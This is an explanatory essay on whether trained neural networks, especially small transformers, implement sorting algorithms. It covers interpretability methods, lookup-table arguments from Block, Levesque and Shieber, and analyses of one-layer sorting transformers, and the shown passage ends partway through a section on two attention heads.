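# Whether trained neural networks implement algorithms such as sorting, and what task success shows

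## What an algorithm is, and how a transformer computes

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many steps of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers it multiplies by and adds in those steps. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters by adjusting them gradually until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A small network can learn to sort this way, so that it returns 3, 5, 8 when given 8, 3, 5. Nobody gave it a sorting method, so it remains an open question how it sorts the list and what a correct answer shows about the network.

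Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of a network to find out how it computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with behavioural study, in which researchers record only which outputs follow which inputs.

### One function, many algorithms

A mathematical function maps each input to an output, without specifying how to compute it. Sorting, for example, is a function that maps each list of numbers to the same numbers in increasing order. An algorithm is a definite sequence of steps that computes a function, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

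Selection sort finds the smallest number in the list, swaps it to the front, and repeats this on the rest of the list. Given 8, 3, 5, it swaps the 3 with the 8 to get 3, 8, 5, and then swaps the 5 with the 8 to get 3, 5, 8. It makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons on a list of $n$ numbers, or three on this list. Emory University's *Selection Sort* notes that the number of comparisons is quadratic even when the list is already in order.

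Bubble sort goes through the list comparing neighbours, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats this until a full pass makes no swaps. Here the 8 changes places with the 3 and then with the 5, and a second pass changes nothing. On this list, both methods go through the same intermediate arrangement, 3, 8, 5. On the list 5, 8, 3, however, selection sort goes through 3, 8, 5 and bubble sort goes through 5, 3, 8. Someone who watches the list change on a single input may therefore be unable to tell two algorithms apart.

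Counting sort can sort a list without ever checking whether one number, such as 3, is less than another, such as 8. It keeps "one bucket per possible key value" (Kagel, *counting sort*, 2006), so for numbers from 1 to 9 it has nine counters. Given the list 8, 3, 5, it adds one to counter 8, counter 3 and counter 5, then goes through the counters from 1 to 9 and writes out each number as many times as it was counted. Open Data Structures' *Counting Sort and Radix Sort* explains that such methods escape the speed limit on sorting by comparison because they use a number's value as an address.

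How finely to describe an algorithm's steps is partly a matter of choice. *Mathematical Informatics* (Seiller, 2026) compares two textbook versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, while the other takes the remainder after division in a single step. Repeated subtraction is one way to get a remainder, so every program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the remainder version, but the reverse is not true. Similarly, two people could describe the same network at different levels of detail and both be right.

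Right answers can also come from something that hardly counts as an algorithm, such as a lookup table, which stores the answer to every possible input and computes nothing. For lists of three different digits from 1 to 9, it would need only 504 entries. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine with a stored reply to anything someone might say to it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) report a consensus among philosophers that this machine, now usually called Blockhead, would not be intelligent however good its replies. They also take seriously the possibility that real networks work this way, as networks can memorise the answers to millions of examples whose labels are random. Right answers can also come from a heuristic, a rule that works for some inputs but not all. For example, "Move the first number to the end"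 sorts 8, 3, 5 correctly but fails on the other five orderings of the same numbers.

We can ask four questions about a network that sorts. Are its outputs correct? Does it produce them with an algorithm, or with a lookup table or a set of heuristics? If it uses an algorithm, which one? And does it have a general concept of order that it can use elsewhere, for instance to judge whether 5 lies between 3 and 8? Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Blockhead gives the right replies without an algorithm for conversation, and the sorting routine in any programming language runs a known algorithm without error, though few people would say the routine has a concept of order.

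That a neural network can implement a sorting algorithm is not in doubt, because someone has built one by hand. The basic ingredient is a unit called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. With it, the larger of two numbers is

$$\max(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + y.$$

For 8 and 3 this gives 5 + 3 = 8, and for 3 and 8 it gives 0 + 8 = 8. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, combined such pieces into a network that sorts 16,384 numbers exactly. It uses bitonic sort, which compares the same pairs of positions whatever the list contains. The network has 112 billion parameters, of which all but 15.4 million are zero. A network can therefore represent an exact sorting algorithm, but Huybrechs chose the parameters instead of training them, so this does not show that training would produce such a network.

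### Training on examples

The networks in most of the sorting experiments are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In language models, tokens are words or fragments of words, and the splits can be odd. Millière and Buckner mention that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took 940 as one token and 941 as two. In a sorting experiment, each number is one token.

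The network is trained to predict the next token. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and the correct answer is the token that comes next, so the targets are the input sequence shifted by one place (*Deep learning for pedestrians*, 2025). Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, put sorting into this form by writing the unsorted list, then a separator token, then the sorted list. If the list is 8, 3, 5, the network should predict 3 at the separator, 5 at the 3 that follows, and 8 at the 5 after that. The error, or loss, at each of these positions is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. After each batch of examples, the training procedure shifts every parameter slightly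 in the direction that lowers the loss.

This procedure does not specify a method of sorting. Any internal process that puts high probability on the right tokens has a low loss, whether or not it resembles a textbook algorithm such as selection sort or counting sort. We can at least rule out that the network stores whole answers. Gatmiry and colleagues trained for 60,000 rounds on batches of 4,096 fresh lists, about 246 million lists in all. For lists of 32 different numbers between 1 and 512, a size that occurs in their experiments, there are more than $10^{86}$ possible inputs, so almost every test list is absent from the training data.

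A transformer's design restricts what training can find. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, point out that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one run it cannot repeat a step as many times as a long list might require. The network can loop because it runs once for each token it writes, with everything written so far as part of its input. A transformer that writes a sorted list smallest first therefore resembles selection sort from the outside, whatever it computes within each run. We still need to explain what happens within one run, for example when the network has written 3 and must produce 5.

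### Attention as a weighted lookup

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them, so the vector at each position is a running total of what the layers have added there. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

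A head multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix of parameters to get a query, $q$. With two further matrices it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every position $j$ it can read from. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. For a single query it reads

$$a_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

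where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The product $q\cdot k_j$ is a score for how well position $j$ fits the query. The expression on the left, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) calls attention a continuous analogue of a dictionary. An ordinary dictionary returns the one entry whose key matches, and attention returns a blend of all entries in which the better matches count for more.

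Suppose the network has just written 3, and the scores for the input numbers 8, 3 and 5, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, are 1, −1 and 3. (The example leaves out the scores for the separator and the 3 just written.) The exponentials are 2.72, 0.37 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.12, 0.02 and 0.87. If the values were the numbers themselves, the head would output about 5.3, mostly 5 with some 8. Tripling the scores raises the weight on 5 to 0.998, so with large enough differences between scores the blend becomes very nearly a lookup of a single value. In a real network the values are vectors, and later parts turn the mixture into a prediction. The scores here are invented, but a trained network has to produce scores that favour 5 after a 3 and 8 after a 5, and do the same for every list.

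### Kinds of evidence

Accuracy on new inputs is the simplest evidence, and it shows whether the network's outputs are correct over the range tested. When inputs almost never repeat, high accuracy is also strong evidence that the network isn't using a lookup table. But it is little evidence of which algorithm the network uses, because all correct algorithms for a function produce the same output for any given input.

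Length generalisation means correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. Zhou and colleagues take it as a sign that a network has learned the correct algorithm, because such an algorithm usually isn't limited to a particular length. They trained a transformer to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 tokens, and it counted almost perfectly in sequences of 100. Heuristics that only suit short lists should fail this test.

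Failure at greater lengths is harder to interpret, because the cause may lie outside the method. Many transformers attach a code to each token to mark its position. Gatmiry and colleagues left these codes out, reasoning that a network with absolute positions cannot handle sequences longer than those it was trained on. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the counting network of Zhou and colleagues used learned position codes and still handled sequences of twice the training length. This was probably because its training text packed many short sequences end to end, so the codes for later positions were trained too.

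Success at the training lengths also cannot guarantee success at longer ones. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, asked how long the training examples must be for perfect performance on them to ensure perfect performance at every length. They proved that for transformers in general, with two or more layers, no computable formula gives this length. For transformers that calculate with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do, a bound exists, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program the network has to learn.

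The remaining methods examine the network's internals. If the network is small enough, researchers can read its weights, the parameters used for multiplication, and work out what they compute. With a single layer and a vocabulary of 100 numbers, the attention scores for every ordered pair of numbers fit into a table of 10,000 entries. Additional layers make this much harder because each one works on the mixture the layer below produces.

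A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given quantity from a network's internal values, for example the largest number in the list. If the probe succeeds on new lists, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any judgement. Probes could still tell past from present in these networks' internal values 78 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Probes did almost equally well on networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since probe accuracy fell to between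 60 and 63 per cent for networks that started with random vectors.

A powerful probe may also perform the computation itself. The vectors for 8, 3 and 5 must together identify the three numbers, so a large enough probe with access to all three vectors could learn to sort the numbers, and its success would not be evidence that the network sorts. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels.

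Researchers have to change something inside a network to find out what it uses. In ablation, they remove or blank a part and see what depends on it. Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from transformers that all sorted perfectly at the training length. Some still sorted perfectly, but the others got almost no lists right, a difference that their outputs at that length had not shown before the removal.

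In an intervention, researchers set an internal value by hand and observe how the output changes. They often use activation patching, in which the new value comes from a run on another input. For example, one could run a network trained to sort on 8, 3, 5, save an internal value when it has written 3, and put that value in the same place during a run on 8, 3, 6. If the network now writes 5, which is not in its list, then the value carries information about the next number and later parts of the network depend on it. Formal criteria for when a network implements an algorithm build on such tests.

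Probes and interventions also work together. Once a linear probe has found the direction $w$ along which a vector $h$ encodes some property, researchers can delete that component,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and let the network continue from $\tilde h$. Barez and colleagues describe this as amnesic probing. A sharp fall in accuracy suggests that the network was using the property, provided the deletion did not damage other information along with it. If accuracy holds up the result is less clear, because the network may keep a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

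## A transformer trained on a laptop to sort lists

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, people disagreed over whether it did anything more than reproduce statistical patterns in text. In an essay titled "GPT-4: It's not 'just statistics'", Jacob Bayless argued that it did, and supported his argument with a small sorting experiment. GPT-4's training data must have included many descriptions of sorting, so a correct answer could come from repeating one of them. Bayless trained his network only on lists, and he pointed out to critics that its training data contained no description of sorting, no test for whether a list is sorted and no sorting algorithm.

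Bayless used nanoGPT, a compact public program by Andrej Karpathy for training small GPT-type transformers. Training took about one day on a laptop with a single external graphics card, according to Bayless's download page for the network, *tas_list_sorting*. The lists contain numbers from 0 to 99 separated by comma tokens. A list can take up to 127 of the 256 tokens the network can handle at once, which leaves room for the answer. The user types the unsorted list, a colon and an opening bracket, and the network continues with the sorted list.

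At intervals during training, Bayless tested the current version of the network, called a checkpoint, on ten lists. A list counted as correct only if every number was in the right place. One checkpoint left the same number out of every list, so it failed all ten, even if the other numbers were in order.

According to the download page, the finished network is right about 90 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, that would mean about one wrong step in 400 on a list of 43 numbers. But ten lists are a small sample. A network that sorts 90 per cent of lists correctly gets all ten right only 35 per cent of the time, so the scores of neighbouring checkpoints can differ by chance. Bayless later repeated the test at a finer resolution and found that the share of imperfect lists was still falling.

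### Why a table of answers does not fit

Bayless compared two hypotheses. The first is that the network has memorised statistical regularities of sorted lists, for example that they tend to start near 0 and end near 99, and that they never decrease. The second is that training has produced a network that carries out a sorting algorithm. He begins his argument for the second by counting the possible lists.

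The lists in the experiment fitted into 128 characters, enough for 43 two-digit numbers separated by commas. Each number can take any of 100 values, so there are $100^{43} = 10^{86}$ possible lists of that length. Bayless put the chance that a given test list was also in the training set at less than $10^{-70}$. For lists of this length, that is true as long as the network trained on fewer than $10^{16}$ of them. To reach that number in a day, the laptop would have had to process more than 100 billion lists a second.

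There are far fewer possible answers than inputs, because all orderings of the same numbers have the same sorted list. A sorted list depends only on how often each number occurs. One can write it as a row of 43 marks, one for each item, with 99 dividers to separate the 0s from the 1s, the 1s from the 2s and so on. The number of such rows is the number of ways to choose places for 43 marks among 142 symbols:

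$$\binom{142}{43} \approx 5\times 10^{36}.$$

On average, about $2\times 10^{49}$ inputs share each answer. The whole network had to fit in the 8 gigabytes of memory (fewer than $10^{11}$ bits) on the graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 2070, so the network could not have stored even all the possible answers, let alone a separate entry for each input.

Knowing what sorted lists look like is not enough either. Suppose a network ignores its input and always writes the single most likely sorted list. The most likely ones contain 43 different numbers, because these have the most orderings, and each of them is the right answer with probability

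$$\frac{43!}{100^{43}} \approx 6\times 10^{-34}.$$

A network that gets most long lists right must therefore be extracting a lot of information from each new input.

To sort any of the $10^{86}$ lists, though, it needs to extract no more than a tally of how often each of the 100 numbers occurs, as in counting sort. No count exceeds 43, so each fits into six bits and the whole tally into 600 bits.

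When readers discussed the essay online, a critic suggested that the distribution of sorted lists is highly redundant, so a network could compress it into something small without learning any sorting algorithm. Bayless replied that regularities such as the steady increase save some space, but not nearly enough to sort long lists without errors in so few parameters. The tally supports him, since $5\times 10^{36}$ candidates remain if all we know is that the answer never decreases.

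Still, the critic was right that a compact statistic could be enough to sort a list, because the tally is one. But the network would have to compute a new tally for every list and then write the numbers out in order, which is counting sort. The same network could therefore both use a statistic and run an algorithm, so the contrast in the essay's title is less sharp than it looks.

The critic also distinguished functions from algorithms, arguing that training only produces a function that agrees with sorting on many inputs and differs on others, so the network is an approximation and not an algorithm. Bayless answered that transformers can express sorting programs, and cited work on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The critic dismissed RASP as new and untested.

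The distinction is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. To produce each token, the network carries out a fixed series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. These steps are an algorithm for whatever function the network computes, including its mistakes. We want to know whether they amount to a recognisable sorting method that sometimes goes wrong. A person who sorts cards by selection sort and misreads one card in 400 is still using selection sort, even though they too only approximate the sorting function. Bayless's answer also has a gap, because RASP programs, like the sorting network that Huybrechs built by hand, show what a transformer could contain but are no evidence of what this one learned in a day of training.

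### Tables that are possible only in principle

The idea of getting every answer right from a table appeared earlier in philosophy. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine, now called Blockhead, to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time the user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. The machine meets this definition, but Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness in its replies came from the programmers.

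Block knew how large the machine would be. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure he called arbitrary, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that this doesn't matter to his argument, because a definition has to hold in every logically possible case, so one counterexample refutes it even if nobody could ever build the machine.

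A sorting version of the machine would have an entry for each of the $10^{86}$ lists. It would sort all of them perfectly without comparing or counting anything, so perfect outputs on every input do not logically imply a sorting algorithm. But Bayless was making a claim about a real network on a graphics card, which could not hold that many entries. Anyone who suspects that this network is a lookup table would need to describe a table small enough to fit on the card, and Block's argument doesn't include one.

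Block also considered changing the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if the resources it needs do not grow exponentially with the length of the task. He replied that anyone who made this change would be conceding his main point, that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside a system. Bayless made a similar concession in the size argument about sorting, because he could not rule out a lookup table from the correct answers alone and also had to use a fact about the network itself, its size.

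Saving enough memory turns a lookup table for sorting into an algorithm, whereas Block thought programmers could find many tricks to reduce his conversation machine's memory without making it any smarter. Suppose a sorting machine reads the list one number at a time and follows a branching tree, with a separate branch for every sequence so far. After 43 numbers the tree has $10^{86}$ endpoints. If the machine merges all branches that contain the same numbers in a different order, $5\times 10^{36}$ endpoints remain. If it then records its position in the tree as 100 counts, instead of giving each endpoint its own place in memory, it needs only 600 bits. A machine that keeps 100 counts and reads the answer off them is running counting sort, but there is no obvious point at which the table became an algorithm.

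### How long the lists have to be

A table for lists of three digits would fit almost anywhere, so the size argument works only for lists long enough that their table would not fit. The computer scientists Hector Levesque and Stuart Shieber each worked out such a limit.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque imagined a room in which someone who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums with the help of a book. The room is a simpler version of John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. Levesque's Book A is a pure lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The reader uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until the last number leads to the sum.

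Book A would need $10^{200}$ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque gives as about $10^{100}$ (the usual estimate is nearer $10^{80}$). A book with $10^{20}$ entries, about the most he thought anyone could build, would contain a randomly chosen list with a probability of only $10^{-180}$. But $10^{20}$ entries are exactly enough for the sums of two ten-digit numbers. Right answers to that easier task are therefore no evidence of addition, because the person might just be looking them up.

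For numbers from 0 to 99, a table of $10^{20}$ entries covers lists of ten. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, set a more generous limit by asking how much the whole universe could store. He was defending the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, against Block's machine. He divided the volume of the accessible universe by the smallest region that could hold one bit and rounded the result up to $10^{200}$ bits. A table needs an entry for every possible question, and the number of possible questions doubles with each bit of length. A memory the size of the universe therefore runs out once a question carries more than

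$$\log_2 10^{200} \approx 670 \text{ bits}.$$

English text carries about one bit per character, so this is around 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

Block accepted that a machine built for a long enough test might collapse into a black hole, but he guessed that human conversation wouldn't require one that large. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit into a human head. Shieber answered with the holographic principle, a result from quantum gravity that limits the information in a region by its surface area, whatever matter is made of. This lowers his estimate of how much information the universe can hold to about $10^{120}$ bits. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the limit further by accounting for the time signals take to travel. A blog post about that work, *In support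 of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the longest test that a memorising machine could pass at a few seconds.

Shieber's limits do not rule out that a lookup table for the sorting task could exist somewhere in the universe. A list of 43 numbers from 0 to 99 carries about 286 bits, so the table would hold about $10^{86}$ sorted lists. A memory of $10^{120}$ bits would be too small for such a table only if the lists had more than 60 numbers, and a memory of $10^{200}$ bits only if they had more than 100.

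A lookup table that would fit in the universe may still be too large for the laptop's graphics card. There are $10^{12}$ lists of six numbers, and the card has fewer than $10^{11}$ bits of memory, so it cannot hold a complete table for lists of six or more numbers. A table for lists of three or four numbers would fit, with a million or 100 million entries, so only the network's success on the longer lists is evidence against a table.

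This argument also requires that the network can sort most lists, and not just the ones in the test. Shieber compares the inference to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. The share of darts that land in the red indicates how much of the board is red, and the estimate improves quickly as the number of darts grows. If a system is right on fewer than half of all possible inputs, the chance that it gets more than three quarters of $k$ random ones right is less than

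$$e^{-k/16}.$$

For 100 inputs this is about one in 500, and for 1,000 it is about one in $10^{27}$. For the ten lists that Bayless used at each checkpoint, the formula gives 0.54, which excludes very little. The exact calculation gives stronger evidence, since a network that is right on half of all lists gets at least eight out of ten right only about 5 per cent of the time. The evidence becomes much stronger when many checkpoints in a row do well. Even one correct answer on a random list of 43 numbers is also hard to explain by memorisation, because the training lists would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible long lists.

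Testing on random lists of up to 43 numbers between 0 and 99 supports a conclusion about other lists of that kind, but not about longer ones.

### From "no table" to an algorithm

Even if the network isn't a table of whole lists, it may still contain smaller tables. One critic asked how much the parts of the training and test lists overlapped. They must have overlapped a great deal, because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a single list of 43 numbers contains 903 pairs of positions. The training lists will therefore have included every pair many times, and the network could have memorised which number in each pair comes first.

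Levesque's other books suggest why this wouldn't count against an algorithm. Book B is a pamphlet with a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for combining them. To add 47 and 38, the reader looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then looks up 4 and 3 and adds the carried 1 to get 8, giving 85. Levesque holds that someone who follows Book B is really adding, even though every step is a lookup or a rule for moving digits.

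Levesque then considers larger tables. Book D has a 100 by 100 table for adding two digits at a time, and Book C uses a device that stores all $10^{20}$ sums of two ten-digit numbers. He counts both as addition, because the reader still breaks the problem into parts, looks up the answer to each part and combines the answers. A network that had memorised the order of all 10,000 pairs and combined these facts to sort a list would be like the reader of Book D.

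The checkpoint that left the same number out of every list is consistent with this account. The repeated omission suggests that the network handled that number with some shared part that was faulty or not yet trained, just as a wrong entry for 7 plus 8 in Book B would cause a mistake in every sum that used it. If the network stored answers to whole lists, one would expect its mistakes to differ from list to list. This evidence is only indirect, since nobody looked inside the network at that checkpoint to find the part.

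Levesque argues that when a lookup table is impossible, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart and assemble the answer piece by piece. If such a procedure works for any list of numbers, or can easily be adapted to do so, he thinks we should call it addition, however strange it looks. In support, he cites a 1962 multiplication method that takes far fewer steps than the one taught in school but is still multiplication.

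This step is weaker than the argument against the table when applied to the laptop network. Levesque's procedures are always right, and he can read Book B and see that it extends to longer lists with perhaps one more page of instructions. The laptop network is wrong on about one list in ten, and its outputs do not show how it would extend. It could also be using heuristics, which fall between a table and a general method. For instance, it could sort lists well when the numbers are spread out but output the wrong number of copies when the same number occurs many times. Such a network could still be 90 per cent accurate, and the size argument cannot exclude it.

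Critics also argued that Bayless could not say the network had learned an algorithm that works for any input, because it still made mistakes and he had trained and tested it on a single kind of list. One asked what would happen with a list of letters. Bayless replied that the program would stop with an error because the network has no tokens for letters. He asked whether anyone would expect a different result if he had included letters and defined an order for them.

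Bayless has the stronger argument about letters. To the network, 3 and 8 are arbitrary symbols, and it can learn their order only from examples. It has no basis for placing a symbol it has never seen, whatever sorting method it uses. A person asked to sort words in an unfamiliar alphabet would have the same problem.

Longer lists are a fairer test, because they can use the same symbols and sort order as the training lists. Awasthi and Gupta (2023) report that the accuracy of transformers on tasks such as addition drops sharply when the inputs are longer than those in training. Their remedy, which they tested mainly on sorting, is to train the network on a simpler, related task at the same time. Bayless's results do not show whether his network learned a procedure that would sort lists of any length or one that depends on the lengths it trained on.

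They also don't show which procedure the network uses. Bayless pointed out that the network may not have finished when it writes 99, because it must still check how many 99s the input contained. Repeats are almost unavoidable: if the numbers are drawn at random, only about one in 43,000 lists of 43 numbers has none. Repeats rule out at least one simple method, always moving on to the next larger number, which Qi and Zhong found in a transformer they had trained on lists without repeats.

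## How a one-layer transformer sorts

Qi and Zhong found that their network sorts by a method we can call next-larger lookup. At each step, the network finds the smallest input number greater than the one it has just written, and writes that number next. Given 8, 3, 5, it starts with 3, then writes 5, the smallest input number above 3, and then 8. The network has one layer, one attention head and only about 15,000 parameters, so Qi and Zhong could read the method from its weights.

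In October 2023, Callum McDougall posted a similar network as a puzzle for other researchers in *Mech Interp Challenge October*, and he discussed the solutions a month later in *Mech Interp Challenge November*. The network's single layer has two attention heads and no feed-forward network, so it sorts using attention alone. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) credit McDougall with explaining how this network sorts. They trained many versions of it to find out how the method develops. In their baseline version, each list contains ten different numbers from 0 to 50, so the vocabulary has 52 tokens, including the separator.

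### Two tables that describe a head

An attention head weights the positions it can read from and passes on information from them. In a network this small, we can multiply the head's matrices together to get one table for each of these jobs. Urdshals and Urdshals write the query-key matrix and the output-value matrix as

$$W_{QK} = W_E W_Q W_K^{T} W_E^{T}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_E W_V W_O W_U.$$

Here $W_E$ turns each token into a vector of 96 numbers, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn these vectors into queries and keys of 48 numbers. $W_V$ produces the values, $W_O$ turns the head's weighted sum of values back into a vector of 96 numbers, and $W_U$ turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. The $T$ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Both products are 52 × 52 matrices.

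The entry in row 3, column 5 of the query-key matrix is the score, before division by $\sqrt{d}$, that a 5 in the list receives when the network has just written 3. Row 5 of the output-value matrix shows how much reading from a 5 raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Neither matrix includes the position codes or layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network. Qi and Zhong's network has no layer normalisation, and they found that the positions of the numbers it reads have very little effect on the scores.

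McDougall found that the largest entries in each row of the query-key matrix belong to numbers slightly larger than the one just written, so the head reads mainly from the next larger number. The largest entries in the output-value matrix are on the diagonal, so the head copies the number it reads to the output by raising that number's score.

To see this on the list 8, 3, 5, suppose that a number larger than the one just written gets a score of 7 minus the gap between them, and that every other token gets −4. After the separator, let each number's score be 7 minus the number itself. These scores are invented, and already divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The softmax then gives the following weights:

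| Just written | Weight on 3 | Weight on 5 | Weight on 8 | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 8 |

Suppose also that the output-value matrix has 10 in every diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere. After the network has written 3, the score for 5 as the next token is 9.5, the score for 8 is 0.5, and all other scores are close to 0. A second softmax over the 52 tokens gives 5 a probability of 0.996.

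Numbers that are close together are harder to separate. If the list contains 4 and 5, their scores after a 3 are 6 and 5, so the head puts 73 per cent of its weight on the 4 and 27 per cent on the 5. In general, if scores fall by $g$ for each increase of 1 in the number, the weights of two candidates $\delta$ apart differ by a factor of $e^{g\delta}$. A network sorting closely spaced numbers therefore needs scores that fall steeply.

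### Likeness to textbook methods

Next-larger lookup resembles selection sort because both produce the smallest remaining number at each step. But selection sort keeps track of the remaining numbers by moving the finished ones to the front. The network never marks numbers as finished and needs only the last number it wrote, since every input number up to that value is already in the output. Selection sort also checks the remaining numbers one at a time, while an attention head scores them all at once.

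The network has a learned score for each ordered pair of tokens, much like the tables of two-digit sums in Levesque's Book D. It has no general test for whether one number is larger than another. Counting sort also uses a number's value to look something up, but unlike next-larger lookup, it records how often each number occurs.

The network therefore fails on lists with repeated numbers. Given 3, 3, 5, it writes 3, then 5, the smallest number above 3, and leaves out the second 3. Letting the head read from equal numbers as well would not help, because the network would then keep writing 3, with no record of how many it had already written. Selection sort and counting sort both handle this list correctly.

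A learned table can also be accurate in some places and poor in others. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the parts of the baseline network's query-key matrices that do the sorting into nine regions. In the five regions next to the diagonal, which cover nearly all the steps in the training lists, the average loss was between 0.02 and 0.04. Three regions further from the diagonal handle large gaps, and each covers less than half a per cent of the steps. Their average losses were between 0.30 and 0.62, and a loss of 0.6 means the network gave the correct number a probability of only about 55 per cent. In one of these three regions, the scores tended to rise with larger numbers, when they should fall.

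Qi and Zhong found a similar flaw. Their lists contained ten different numbers from 0 to 14, so the next number could be at most six higher. When the gap was six, which is rare, their network gave more attention to the number it had just written than to the correct next one. It still sorted every possible set of ten numbers correctly, and Qi and Zhong think this is because it had seen all the lists with such a gap during training. Next-larger lookup therefore describes both networks well for common gaps but less accurately for rare ones.

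### A method that can handle repeats

Qi and Zhong also trained networks on lists with repeated digits and found that the kind of attention made a large difference. In causal attention, which language models use, each position can read only itself and earlier positions, and the network writes the sorted list one number at a time. In bidirectional attention, every position can read the whole input, and their bidirectional network produced all the sorted numbers at once.

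The bidirectional network learned a different method. For an input list $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$, it gives each possible digit $x$ a score of

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\, a_i - x) + (k + 0.5)\,x,$$

and the digit with the highest score is the one that belongs in place $k$ of the sorted list, counting from 0. The sum falls as $x$ rises, and it falls faster the more input numbers lie below $x$. The last term rises by $k+0.5$ per step, so the total goes up until more than $k$ input numbers lie below $x$, and then goes down.

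For the list 8, 3, 5 and the middle place, $k = 1$, the scores are 4.5 for 3, 5.5 for 5 and 4 for 8, so the answer is 5, which has the highest score. For the list 3, 3, 5 and the same place, the scores are 4.5 for 3 and 3.5 for 5, so the second 3 correctly goes in the middle.

Qi and Zhong matched each part of the formula to a part of the network. Attention spreads almost evenly over the input digits, which produces the sum. In the output-value matrix, the row for each digit traces a curve with straight sides that peaks at that digit, like the terms $\min(0, a_i - x)$. The term that depends on $k$ comes from a token at the start of the input, which gets more attention at later positions. The match isn't perfect, because the network uses a different attention pattern for the first place in the sorted list and puts less attention on 9s.

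The bidirectional network made only two mistakes in a million test lists. The causal network had an easier task, because all its lists had the same length and it could see its own earlier outputs, but it sorted only 98.6 per cent of random lists correctly, and 96.8 per cent of a harder set with many repeats. On a list of five 1s and five 9s, it wrote an 8, which was not in the input. Next-larger lookup copies numbers from the list, so it would be unlikely to produce this error. In the other method, the scores for 8 and 9 differ by only 0.5 at that point, so a small inaccuracy is enough to cause the error.

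Qi and Zhong suspect that the causal network mixes the two methods because it learns next-larger lookup, the easier one, early in training and later moves only part of the way to the other. In its query-key matrix, attention was roughly even among the digits 0 to 4, but still favoured larger numbers among the digits 5 to 9. As a test, they gave the attention head the same query whatever number had just been written, so that it could not use that number. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent and the loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003. This improvement is hard to explain unless the number just written had been leading the network to use a worse method.

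### How two heads share the work

One attention head is enough to look up the next larger number, but the baseline network of Urdshals and Urdshals has two. The network learns to sort within about the first hundred training steps, and for a while both heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads split the numbers from 0 to 50 into separate ranges, each copied by one head, which Urdshals and Urdshals call vocabulary-splitting.

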